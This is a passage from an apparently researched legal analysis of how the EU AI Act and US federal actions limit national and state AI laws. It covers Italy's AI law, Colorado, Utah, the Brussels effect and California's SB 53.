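His argument is most convincing for public authorities' use of their own systems. It is less convincing for a statute that bans private companies from using a lawfully marketed system, because such a ban looks much more like the Swedish rule on jet skis. No provision of the Act settles how far states may go between these two cases.

### The case for uniform rules

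If all 27 states copied the Illinois law, a developer would have to pay for 27 audits a year, possibly all of the same safety framework. Most would probably find little that the first had missed. The cost would matter little to the largest developers but could keep a small European company out of most of its neighbours' markets. Small states would also struggle to hire people who can evaluate a frontier model, while the AI Office can recruit from the whole EU.

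The Act limits how strict member states' own rules can be, but it also sets a minimum for states that would have done less. National authorities have not always been ready to do more. The European Parliament and Council give the late creation of these authorities as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

Uniform rules may also give the EU more influence over companies elsewhere, because a developer has more reason to adapt its product for the whole EU than for Portugal alone. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) contrasts AI with food safety, where differences between member states shrink the market that any one rule covers.

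These arguments are strongest where the Act replaces many possible national duties with one European duty. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius themselves consider uniform rules defensible for high-risk systems. The EU may also have good reasons to leave other systems unregulated, and 27 different sets of rules would divide the market for a harmless program as much as for a dangerous one. But if the EU has wrongly judged a system harmless, the ceiling stops a state that notices the mistake from correcting it through its own product rules.

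### What states keep

The Act leaves states several powers, most of which have little to do with frontier developers.

| What a state may do | Provision | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Protect workers more strictly when employers use AI | Article 2(11) | Applies only to employment |
| Forbid or further restrict remote biometric identification | Article 5(5) | Applies to one technology |
| Protect national security | Article 2(3) | A commercial product rule may still fall under EU law |
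| Regulate matters outside the Act, such as some research | Article 2(6) and 2(8) | Other EU law still applies |
| Act against a dangerous high-risk system that complies with the Act | Article 82 | The Commission reviews the measure |

The exception for workers gives member states the most room to go beyond the Act. It covers laws and collective agreements, and it remains in the amended Act, as marked up in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A recital in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* also leaves national labour law unaffected, including law on health and safety at work, if it complies with EU law. Spain could therefore forbid employers to dismiss people solely because of an algorithm's score, but it could not use the exception to make the developer redesign the algorithm for customers who are not employers.

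The Act reverses its usual approach for remote biometric identification, such as police cameras that recognise faces in a crowd. It bans live use by police in public places except for certain aims, including finding missing people and preventing terrorist attacks. Even for those aims, police may not use it until their member state passes a law permitting it. According to Recital 37 of the Act, a state may refuse permission or grant it for only some of the aims. Germany, for example, could let police use live identification to find a kidnapped child but not to find a suspect.

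Article 2(3) leaves national security to the member states and excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A state can therefore decide how its intelligence service tests a model. A state is less likely to be able to use the exception to regulate models sold to the public. In 2020 the Court of Justice held that EU law still applied to a British law that required telecommunications companies to hand data to intelligence agencies, even though the law had a security purpose.

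The exclusion for research could matter more for frontier AI. The Act does not generally apply to research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market. A state might therefore argue that it can set security rules for a data centre where a company trains a model for internal use. A developer would reply that recital 1 also mentions restrictions on development. The state's argument would be weaker if the company planned to release the model, because the Act's duties on systemic risk cover risks that arise during development.

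Article 82 lets member states act when the Act's requirements prove inadequate. Suppose a system for ranking emergency patients meets every requirement, but a Spanish authority finds that it places stroke victims too low when they describe their symptoms in Catalan. Under the European Commission's *Article 82*, the authority consults the national body that protects fundamental rights and orders the operator to remove the risk by a deadline. The operator must correct every affected system it has supplied in the EU. Spain immediately informs the Commission and the other member states, and the Commission then decides whether the measure is justified.

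One national authority can get an AI system corrected in 27 countries, which no national statute could do. But it can act only on one system at a time and only after evaluating it, so it cannot impose a general duty on developers in advance. A general-purpose chatbot is not normally a high-risk system, and a state worried about a frontier model would have to ask the Commission to act instead.

### Asking the Commission for permission

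Article 114 has a procedure for states that want stricter rules than an EU law allows. Under paragraph 4, a state may ask to keep national rules that already existed when the EU adopted its law, on grounds that include public security and human health. Paragraph 5, which covers new rules, is much narrower. The state needs new scientific evidence about the protection of the environment or the working environment, and the rule must address a problem that is specific to that state and arose after the EU adopted its law.

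The state sends the rule and its reasons to the Commission. The treaty text published by KAN, a German body for workplace safety and standards, gives the Commission six months to approve or reject the rule. The Commission checks whether the rule discriminates arbitrarily, is a disguised restriction on trade or obstructs the internal market. It can take up to six more months if the case is complex and poses no danger to human health. If it does not decide in time, the rule counts as approved. A state may not apply a new rule while it waits for the decision.

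If the Commission approves a state's stricter rule, it must immediately consider whether to propose changing the EU law for all states (paragraph 7). A state with a specific public health problem in a harmonised field must bring it to the Commission, which considers whether to propose EU measures (paragraph 8). The Commission or another state can bring a state that misuses the procedure directly before the Court of Justice (paragraph 9). EU laws must, in appropriate cases, let states take provisional measures under EU control (paragraph 10).

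A new frontier AI law would seldom qualify. Suppose new research showed that models had become much better at helping with biological weapons, and Denmark wanted to require tests for this ability. The evidence would be new, but it would concern public health and security, which are not grounds for a new rule under paragraph 5. The danger would also not be specific to Denmark. Denmark could raise the matter under paragraph 8, but would then have to wait for EU legislation. Paragraph 4 would not help, because Denmark had no such law when the EU adopted the Act.

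The derogation therefore favours states that legislate before the EU does, and the EU passed the AI Act before any member state had a comprehensive AI law. Paragraph 5 has also been hard to use. The Austrian province of Upper Austria tried to ban genetically modified crops, citing its many small and organic farms. The Commission rejected the ban in 2003, and the Court of Justice upheld that decision in 2007 because the province had not shown that the problem was specific to Upper Austria. A Danish rule would have a better chance if new evidence showed that AI-controlled machines injured workers in a type of slaughterhouse found only in Denmark.

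### Italy's AI law

Italy was the first member state to pass a comprehensive AI law, and the Commission intervened while it was still a bill. Member states must notify the Commission of draft technical rules, including rules for online services. If a state fails to notify the Commission, national courts may not enforce those rules against companies. The law firm Hogan Lovells reports that the Commission issued a detailed opinion on the Italian bill on November 5, 2024, stressing that the bill had to align with the AI Act. Cloud Summit's *Italy pioneers Europe's first national AI law amid regulatory tensions*, a less authoritative source, reports that the Commission also warned against unnecessary restrictions on systems that were not high-risk.

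Italy's final AI law took effect on October 10, 2025. Baker Botts' *Italy's AI Law* explains that Article 3(5) rules out obligations beyond those in EU law, and attributes this approach to the Commission's scrutiny. A later Italian statute could override the clause, but until one does, a company can cite it against any reading of the law that would create extra duties.

Italy also dropped two requirements, according to Covington's *Italy Adopts Artificial Intelligence Law* (2025). The bill had required labels on news and other information that AI generated or altered, but the final law relies on the AI Act's general transparency rules. An amendment would also have made public bodies keep the servers of their AI systems in Italy. The final law only recommends that they prefer suppliers that keep "strategic" data in Italian data centres.

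The evidence that the Commission's opinion changed the law is strongest for Article 3(5). The labelling rule overlapped with the AI Act's own rules on synthetic content, so Italian legislators might have removed it as a duplicate anyway. The server requirement came from a parliamentary amendment, not the government's original bill, so its removal is weak evidence of the opinion's effect.

Italy kept the two government agencies it had chosen to supervise AI, although the Commission had questioned whether they were independent enough, as Cleary Gottlieb's *Italy Adopts the First National AI Law in Europe* notes. Italy's AI law changed national rules on labour, healthcare, copyright and crime, and created an offence of spreading harmful deepfakes. The law's general principles impose no new compliance duties on providers or deployers, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #29*. Jones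 Day's *Italy's AI Compliance Push Enters A New Phase* (2026) reports that the government gave preliminary approval to implementing decrees on June 10, 2026.

Italy's experience is only a partial test of whether the Act displaces national AI safety law. The Commission's opinion appears to have kept extra duties out of Italy's law, but Italy had not proposed audits or pre-release tests for frontier models.

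### Who writes the details

Many of the Act's duties are too general for a company to apply without further guidance. For example, a provider of a high-risk system must reduce the remaining risk to an "acceptable" level. If its hiring program wrongly rejects 6 percent of qualified applicants over 50 and 4 percent of younger ones, the provider cannot tell from the Act whether the difference is acceptable. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply methods for measuring and documenting such risks and deciding what to do about them. A company may use other methods, but if it follows the standards, it is presumed to comply with the Act.

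The Commission requests these standards, and two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write them. Their members, like ISO's, are national standards bodies. Gill-Pedro cites research finding that large companies have disproportionate influence on this work because they can supply the expertise and staff. He also doubts that standards bodies know enough about fundamental rights. A Dutch minister who considers a draft too lenient can ask the Dutch standards body to object, but cannot impose a stricter version on providers by decree. National standards bodies may not publish standards that conflict with a harmonised one.

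For general-purpose models, the details come from a Code of Practice. Independent experts drafted it with input from developers, researchers, campaigners and governments, and the Commission published it in July 2025. The Code covers transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but most of the relevant providers of the most advanced models have signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

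The Code has less legal force than a harmonised standard. Providers can rely on it to demonstrate compliance if the Commission and the member states' representatives on the European AI Board have assessed it as adequate. But according to the recitals of the Omnibus, the Code's legal effect is limited and it does not create a presumption of conformity. The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to approve the Code through a formal implementing act. A developer that refuses to sign must still meet the Act's duties and show how it does so.

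A voluntary code cannot displace national law by itself. The limit on how strict national rules can be comes from the duties in the Act that the Code explains. If the Code called for too little evidence about a model's ability to help with cyberattacks, Sweden could argue on the AI Board for a revision, but it probably could not make the stronger requirement compulsory for developers that sell in Sweden.

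### When the details arrive late

CEN and CENELEC missed their August 2025 deadline for the high-risk standards. The European Commission warned that the delay jeopardized the start of the high-risk rules, because companies need the standards to know how to comply and authorities need them to know what to check. The Omnibus then moved the start of the rules for uses such as hiring and policing from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. The rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices now start on August 2, 2028.

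A provider that sells at least one unit of a system before the new date can generally keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, unless it significantly changes the design. A hiring program launched in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale for years without meeting those requirements.

Suppose the Netherlands passed a temporary law requiring developers to test hiring software for bias before sale during the 16-month delay. A developer would have a strong case for asking a Dutch court to set the law aside. The Netherlands could argue that the Act should not block stricter national rules until the duties that justify blocking them apply. But the Act has been in force since August 2024, and the article that defines its scope has applied since February 2025. The EU also chose the new date deliberately, and a Dutch duty would partly undo that choice.

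The Dutch government could achieve much of the same goal by putting the duty on employers. Under Article 2(11), it could forbid them to use hiring software that had not passed a bias test, provided that the rule protected workers' rights and was proportionate. Developers would then have a commercial reason to run the test. No similar exception covers a rule for landlords who use software to choose tenants, so whether such a rule was upheld could depend on how far the Court of Justice thinks the Act harmonises the use of AI.

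## What has displaced American state AI laws without an act of Congress?

Without a new statute from Congress, opponents of state AI laws have relied on lawsuits, an executive order, a proposed agency statement and a letter to a state senator. By the end of November 2026, none of these had led a court to rule that federal law preempts a state AI law. But Colorado had replaced its AI Act with a narrower law, and Utah's frontier AI bill had died.

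### The kinds of preemption

A federal statute can include a clause that says which state laws it displaces, which lawyers call express preemption. Section 230, a 1996 provision that protects websites from liability for what their users post, has such a clause. In August 2025 a federal judge relied on it to strike down a California law that required large platforms to block deceptive election deepfakes. A developer could not use Section 230 to avoid a safety audit, because the audit does not concern users' posts.

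Courts can also infer preemption where Congress did not mention state law. Field preemption applies when Congress has regulated a subject so thoroughly that it left no room for state law. In 1988 the Supreme Court held that the Natural Gas Act preempted a Michigan law about the finances of gas companies on this ground. Congress has created no comparable scheme for AI.

Conflict preemption applies when a company cannot obey both state and federal law, or when a state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. ICLE, a law and economics research centre, illustrates the first situation with a 2011 case about generic drugs. State law required stronger warnings, but federal rules did not let the manufacturers change their labels on their own, so the claims against them failed. Obstruction is harder to predict because judges can disagree about what Congress wanted. In fields that states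 have traditionally regulated, such as health, safety and consumer protection, courts generally presume that Congress did not mean to displace state law unless it made that purpose clear.

An executive order cannot void a state law by itself, because it is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. An agency can displace state law by making binding rules, if Congress has given it the power to do so. A president can therefore tell agencies to use their existing powers against state AI laws, but cannot give them new powers.

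### Airbags and drug labels

Two Supreme Court cases show that whether a federal policy displaces state law can depend on the policy's form. In *Geier v. American Honda Motor Co.* (2000), Alexis Geier was injured when her 1987 Honda hit a tree. The car had seat belts but no airbag, and she argued that it should have had one under local law. Federal rules at first required manufacturers to fit airbags or other automatic restraints in only 10 percent of their new cars. The Department of Transportation had deliberately chosen a gradual start and a mix of devices, partly to avoid a public backlash. The Court held 5–4 that federal law barred Geier's claim because requiring an airbag in every similar car would have obstructed this plan.

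In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), by contrast, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) approval of a drug label did not block a lawsuit under state law. Diana Levine, a Vermont musician, lost her forearm after an injected anti-nausea drug entered an artery. The label warned of this danger but did not forbid the method of injection. The Court ruled that she could still sue because the manufacturer could have strengthened the warning without waiting for the FDA's approval. In 2006 the FDA had claimed, in the introduction to a new rule, that lawsuits like hers interfered with its work. The Court gave that claim no weight because the FDA had not given states a chance to comment on it and had previously taken the opposite view.

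A federal AI policy would need to resemble the airbag rule to override state safety law in this way. Suppose Congress let an agency regulate the testing of frontier models, and the agency let developers choose between internal and external tests for five years so that it could compare the results. A state that required external tests would obstruct that plan. No agency has made such a rule, and a general preference for light regulation is not enough. In 2002 the Supreme Court unanimously allowed a lawsuit over a boat without a propeller guard, even though the Coast Guard had decided not to require them.

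### From the moratorium to the executive order

Supporters of preemption tried Congress first. In May 2025 the House passed the ten-year moratorium as part of a budget bill, and Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, promoted a Senate version tied to broadband funds. On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it. That vote overstates the opposition, because Cruz himself voted for removal after a compromise collapsed. But the opposition did include Republicans. *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) cites a letter against the moratorium from 17 Republican governors. In December 2025, Republicans dropped a second attempt from the annual defence bill.

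President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. The order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), gives several agencies tasks with deadlines. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) found that only the Justice Department had met its deadline.

| Task | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department: create a task force to challenge state AI laws | 30 days | Created on January 9, 2026 |
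| Commerce Department: list "onerous" state AI laws | 90 days | No list by June 22 |
| Commerce Department: deny some broadband funds to states on the list | 90 days | No notice by June 22 |
| Federal Communications Commission: consider a federal reporting standard that preempts state laws | 90 days after the list | Waiting for the list on June 22 |
| Federal Trade Commission: explain when its statute preempts state AI laws | 90 days | Proposal on July 1, still not final in late November |
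| White House advisers: recommend legislation | None | Framework published on March 20 |

Broadband Breakfast's review of the year's main preemption efforts, published on November 29, does not mention a list from the Commerce Department either.

The threatened broadband funds are the money left over in a federal programme after states have paid to build networks. Congress may attach conditions to grants, but it has to state them clearly, and agencies cannot invent new ones. Congress created the programme in 2021 without mentioning AI laws, so a state that lost money would have a good case. The order also limits the penalty to what federal law allows.

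The order also directs agencies to consider attaching similar conditions to other grants. A state that had an AI law could receive the money if it agreed not to enforce the law during the grant period. If Illinois accepted a two-year grant on those terms, its frontier law would remain valid but have little effect for two years, and no court would have to decide whether federal law preempted it.

The task force has had more practical effect than the other measures, but it depends on lawsuits, and Jung points out that each lawsuit can challenge only one law. In August 2026 the Justice Department also supported a challenge by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, to Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification" tools, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026).

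In October the attorney general merged the task force into a new Super Intelligence Task Force. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* reports that the new body took over its staff and open cases. The original task force's only job was to challenge state laws. The new one still coordinates the department's civil lawsuits on AI, but it also coordinates prosecutions of criminals and foreign actors who misuse AI, so it may give state laws less attention.

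### The FTC's theory

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. In its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the FTC argues that a company may deceive customers if it steers an AI system away from what they expect, even if it does so to comply with state law. It adds that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme" (FTC, 2026). The commission voted 2–0 to seek comments on the proposal.

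Suppose a developer sells software that ranks job applicants. The developer fears liability under Colorado law if the software rejects too many older applicants, so it adjusts their scores without telling employers. The FTC could call this deceptive because employers expect the software to pick the best candidates. But the developer could tell employers about the adjustment and comply with both laws. The FTC accepts that truthful disclosure may prevent deception, although Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that a notice buried in the terms of service may not be enough.

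This makes it difficult to argue that companies cannot obey both laws. ICLE, which prefers uniform federal policy to a patchwork of state rules, knows of no state AI law that makes compliance with Section 5 impossible, and adds that courts have never found that the FTC Act occupies the field of consumer protection. The FTC could still argue that state laws obstruct the Act. Arnold & Porter suggests it might claim that they push developers into changes that are hard to disclose fully. After *Wyeth*, however, a court would have little reason to defer to a policy statement on this question, though the FTC, unlike the FDA in that case, has invited comments.

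EPIC objects that the FTC is trying to do through a policy statement what only Congress can do. It also argues that the threat of enforcement discourages companies from obeying valid state laws. The threat would have this effect even if the FTC's theory were wrong. A small company might stop checking its hiring software for bias because it cannot afford to defend itself against a federal agency. But it would then risk a lawsuit from Colorado, so the statement might leave it unsure what to do.

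The FTC's theory has little bearing on frontier safety laws. Publishing a safety framework, reporting an incident or paying for an audit does not make a model's answers less accurate. A law that required models to refuse requests for help with biological weapons would affect their output, but a model that openly refuses does not mislead the user. Even if courts accepted the FTC's whole argument, most duties in the California, New York and Illinois laws would probably survive.

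### Colorado

Colorado's 2024 AI Act dealt with discrimination rather than catastrophic risk. It required companies to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" when AI influenced important decisions, such as those about jobs, housing or health care. xAI sued on April 9, 2026, less than three months before the law was due to take effect. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* lists six constitutional claims, none of which is a preemption claim. They concern free speech, interstate commerce, due process and equal protection.

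The Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. It argued that the law violated equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional disparities between groups while exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity. Jung reports that on the same day, Colorado's attorney general agreed to pause enforcement. A magistrate judge blocked enforcement on April 27, and the legislature replaced the law before any court had decided whether it was constitutional.

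Colorado legislators introduced the replacement law on May 1 and passed it on May 9, and Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed it on May 14. It takes effect in January 2027 and gives people rights such as notice when automated tools materially influence important decisions about them. Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026), in *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law*, note that the new law removes two of the old law's most burdensome duties, risk management programmes and annual impact assessments.

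The timing suggests that federal pressure mattered, but opposition within Colorado began well before it. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) reports that Polis expressed reservations when he signed the original law in 2024, and that attempts to amend it failed in the 2025 session. Those attempts came before both the Senate's moratorium vote and the executive order. The new law also drew on recommendations from a group that Polis convened in autumn 2025, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor's enforcement blocked* (2026). The attorney general was already sceptical of the old law, as Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* notes, so he had little reason to resist a pause.

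The content of the new law also points to local causes. Legislators removed the impact assessments, although the Justice Department had not based its case on their cost. They also dropped the diversity exemption that the department had attacked, as Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026) reports, but the exemption no longer had a purpose once they had removed the general duty to prevent discrimination.

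Federal pressure may have done more to help legislators reach agreement. In 2025 they also faced an approaching start date but agreed only to postpone it. In 2026 they passed a replacement law in eight days. By then they had both the working group's proposals and the lawsuit, so it is hard to say which made the difference. Colorado would probably have weakened its law eventually without federal pressure, but perhaps not that spring.

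Less than two months after the law was rewritten, the FTC published a proposal that criticises the new version as well. According to Arnold & Porter, the FTC objects that the law may still make AI companies liable when their customers use AI products in ways that discriminate. Other states may conclude that they gain little by weakening their laws to satisfy the federal government.

### Utah

Utah's HB 286 was much closer to the frontier laws of California and New York. It covered developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations and placed its heaviest duties on those earning at least $500 million a year. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill required safety plans and incident reports, gave whistleblowers a right to sue, and required published child protection plans for popular chatbots that minors might use.

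The White House sent its letter of February 12, 2026 to Kirk Cullimore, the Republican majority leader of the Utah Senate. A majority leader can help keep a bill from reaching a vote, and Utah's legislature meets for only 45 days a year. The White House also rejected the whole bill as "unfixable", which left its sponsor little to negotiate. The sponsor could otherwise have offered to keep only the child protection plans, since the executive order had exempted child safety laws from its proposal for preemption.

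Local cost is a weaker explanation in Utah than in Colorado. Colorado's law would have affected many employers, landlords and hospitals in the state, while HB 286 applied only to companies that train the largest models, few if any of which are in Utah. The state did risk losing some broadband funds, because the Commerce Department could have put it on the list for reductions. It is unknown whether this worried the state's senators.

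The letter therefore probably did more to stop HB 286 than the Justice Department did to change Colorado's law. It came from the senators' own party, addressed one bill, and arrived while that bill was pending. But the Senate might have let the bill die anyway.

### States that legislated anyway

New York's governor signed the state's frontier AI law in December 2025, just over a week after the executive order. Illinois and Connecticut enacted AI laws in 2026, when the task force was already at work and the threat to broadband funds was public. These three cases suggest that federal pressure alone is not enough to stop states from legislating.

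In Connecticut and Colorado, both run by Democrats, the governor's position explains what happened to AI legislation better than the federal government's does. Connecticut's Senate passed broad AI bills in 2024 and 2025, but both died in the House after Governor Ned Lamont opposed them. He signed a bill in 2026, when federal pressure was greater than in either earlier year. Colorado's governor had wanted a narrower law from the start and eventually got one.

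A Republican White House has little influence over the Democratic governors of New York, Illinois and Connecticut, but some Republican officials have also resisted federal control. EPIC cites a December 2025 report that Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida defended his state's right to regulate AI days after the executive order. In September 2026, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general asked Congress not to preempt state AI laws, according to Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026).

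## Do strict AI rules spread to other jurisdictions or discourage them from legislating?

Regulatory spillover is the effect of a rule outside the jurisdiction that made it. The EU cannot void an Illinois statute, but its AI Act might change how a developer treats users in Chicago, or give Illinois legislators a text to copy. Legislators might also decide that the Act makes their own law unnecessary, which would be political crowding out.

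### The California and Brussels effects

In 1995 the political scientist David Vogel described a "California effect", the tendency of strict rules in a large, rich market to raise standards elsewhere. California set tight limits on car exhaust, carmakers that wanted to sell there built cleaner cars, and other states later adopted its limits. Vogel was responding to the fear that governments compete for business by weakening their rules.

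Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, described a European version in 2012 and named it the Brussels effect. In her account, EU rules can govern companies' conduct worldwide without any treaty if five conditions hold:

- The EU market is so large that companies will not give it up.
- The EU has the expertise and legal powers to enforce its rules.
- It chooses stricter rules than most other governments.
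- The rules cover something that cannot easily move elsewhere, such as sales to European consumers.
- Companies would find it difficult or costly to treat the EU differently from other markets.

Bradford calls the last condition non-divisibility. Suppose a developer makes a profit of $2 billion a year in the EU, and a separate European version of its model would cost $200 million a year. If the EU requires a safety measure that would cost $30 million a year to apply in other countries too, the developer will probably apply it everywhere. But if the EU bans a feature that earns $500 million a year in other countries, the developer will pay for the separate version.

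EU rules can spread de facto, when companies follow them in countries that do not require it, or de jure, when other governments pass similar laws. De facto spread can lead to de jure spread, because a company that already bears the cost of a rule has a reason to want the same rule for its competitors. It can also discourage legislation, if legislators see that companies already behave as a law would require.

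### What a developer can divide by country

Developers can cheaply vary how they release a frontier model in each country, but training a separate model for each one is expensive. A rule that made them remove dangerous biological research from the training data would therefore change the model for everyone. Rules on protecting a model's weights would also have effects everywhere, because a thief who copied the weights from a server in Texas could use them in any country.

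After training, a developer can block users in one country, or switch off features or filter answers differently there. Meta's licence for the image-reading models in Llama 3.2, released in September 2024, granted no rights to companies based in the EU, although Europeans could still use products built on the models. Meta blamed uncertainty about European regulation, mainly over privacy. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models did not yet apply.

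A developer can also divide markets by releasing a model in some of them earlier than in others. If EU law required a risk assessment before release and the assessment took three months, the developer could release the model in the United States first. Americans would benefit if the assessment uncovered a flaw, but only after using the model for three months without that protection.

In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung applied Bradford's theory to the draft AI Act and tentatively concluded that both the de facto and the de jure effect were likely for parts of it. They thought the de facto effect most likely among large American technology companies with high-risk systems. Their forecast remains largely untested because the EU has postponed most of the high-risk rules until December 2027 or later. The rules for general-purpose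 models, which were not in the Commission's original draft, are the first real test for frontier AI.

### What companies did after August 2025

The EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025. Most leading developers signed the voluntary Code of Practice, but Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. News From The States' *EU's new AI code of practice could set regulatory standard* describes American companies as split between support and criticism.

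The signatures suggest that the EU market is too valuable to leave, but they are weak evidence of how companies behave elsewhere. Several developers had published safety frameworks before the Code existed, so a framework on a company's website in 2026 may not be a result of EU rules. The evidence would be stronger if companies had followed the Code worldwide even where it went beyond their earlier practice.

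Henry Papadatos, who gave feedback on drafts of the Code, lists several such parts in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). Companies must estimate how likely a harm is as well as how severe it would be, and decide in advance which capabilities would be unacceptable. They must also address four kinds of risk: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. According to Papadatos, no company's framework covered all four comprehensively in July 2025. That September, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its company-wide framework. The timing fits a Brussels effect, but the company had already studied manipulation and might have added it without the Code.

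Companies can also write a compliance document for a single jurisdiction. In December 2025 Anthropic published a framework for complying with California's law, separate from its general safety policy. A state such as Ohio cannot enforce that framework, even though its residents can read it.

The Commission could not fine developers under these rules until August 2026, so their conduct in the first year was largely a response to the prospect of enforcement. Papadatos doubts that even the maximum fine, 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, would deter companies that already spend far more than they earn. The European think tank interface notes that the Code's success depends partly on building the AI Office's regulatory capacity, which is also one of Bradford's conditions. Evidence of a de facto effect is limited so far.

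### The argument for political crowding out

The Commission published the Code on July 10, 2025. In that month's Center for AI Safety newsletter, *EU Publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), Corin Katzke and Dan Hendrycks expected frontier companies to comply and concluded that securing similar American legislation "may no longer be a priority for AI safety".

The remark ends a short news item, without further argument. Just before it, the item notes that the Code turns some existing practices, such as publishing safety frameworks, into formal requirements. The remark concerns what people who work on AI safety should try to achieve, and it covers only legislation similar to the Code. It does not predict that American legislators will lose interest. The same issue reports that Senator Scott Wiener had just expanded SB 53, his California AI safety bill.

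Their reasoning could still lead to crowding out. Suppose an advocacy group can afford only one campaign a year. If the EU has already gotten every large developer to publish a framework, the group may drop its campaign for a state law requiring these frameworks and work on something else. The state bill would lose its best-informed supporters and might die in committee even without opposition.

The Code could replace a state law only if companies applied it worldwide and kept doing so, and if it covered what the state law would have covered. Papadatos points out that it does not cover models used only inside a company, although these are a significant source of loss-of-control risk. Companies also report incidents under the Code to European authorities, so an American emergency agency might learn of a danger late or not at all.

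Companies could also stop following the Code outside Europe. Anthropic said it already followed the practices SB 53 required, but it supported the bill, arguing that without a law, competition might push developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes.

In the same month, Papadatos forecast nearly the opposite of Katzke and Hendrycks. He expected companies to apply the Code beyond Europe and later laws elsewhere to build on it. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) also expected a global impact, but cautioned that experts disagreed about how far other governments would copy EU AI rules.

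### How SB 53 took shape

California had begun to weaken its plans before the Code existed. Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, to hire outside auditors, and to keep dangerous models off the market. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, though he wrote in his veto message that a California-only approach might be warranted, "especially absent federal action by Congress". He also convened a group of experts, which reported in June 2025, and Wiener's new bill followed its recommendations.

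On July 16, six days after the Code appeared, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered amendments to strengthen the bill. Its analysis proposed yearly independent audits from 2030 and a 24-hour deadline for reporting imminent threats. By September the legislature had dropped the audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September analysis, *SB 53* (2025), attributes these cuts to "opposition concerns". It reprints parts of a letter in which three trade groups objected to the bill's treatment of small developers, trade secrets, whistleblowers and penalties. In the reprinted parts, the groups do not argue that the EU's Code had made a state law unnecessary.

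The Center for AI Safety's political arm co-sponsored SB 1047, but the Center is not on the September list of SB 53's supporters. This might reflect the change of priorities suggested in its newsletter. Even if the Center did step back, three other groups were sponsoring SB 53 by the July hearing, dozens of organisations supported it in September, and it passed.

### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), which Governor Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. These companies must publish basic information about each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. They may not retaliate against safety staff who report serious dangers.

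Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have further duties. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model. They must also send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. This last duty covers some of what the EU's Code leaves out. Penalties of up to $1 million per violation apply only to these large developers, and only the attorney general can sue for them.

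California's Office of Emergency Services may accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of the state's incident reporting rules. The federal document must be at least substantially equivalent to those rules, but it need not require developers to report to California. Suppose California accepted voluntary federal guidance with a 72-hour deadline for ordinary reports. A developer could declare that it would follow the guidance and report only to the federal government. If it then took five days to report an incident, it would violate California law, even though it had met California's own 15-day deadline and the guidance was not binding under federal law.

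California's law requires a large developer's framework to describe how it approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The law does not name a standard or require the developer to adopt one. But if a developer commits to an ISO standard in its framework, California can fine it for not following that standard. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must also recommend each year whether to update the law's main definitions. It must consider thresholds in international standards and align its recommendations with a federal definition if that fits the law's purposes. It has no duty to align them with the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, which is a tenth of California's.

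**Local ordinances.** SB 53 overrides any city or county law adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. San Francisco, for example, could not make OpenAI pay for the audits that the legislature removed from the bill, but it could still limit how its own police use AI. The committee lists this clause among the changes made in response to the bill's opponents. A city that wanted stricter rules on catastrophic risk would have to persuade the state legislature.

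### What New York and Illinois copied and added

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before the EU published the Code or California passed SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19 on condition that legislators amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports her objection that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026.

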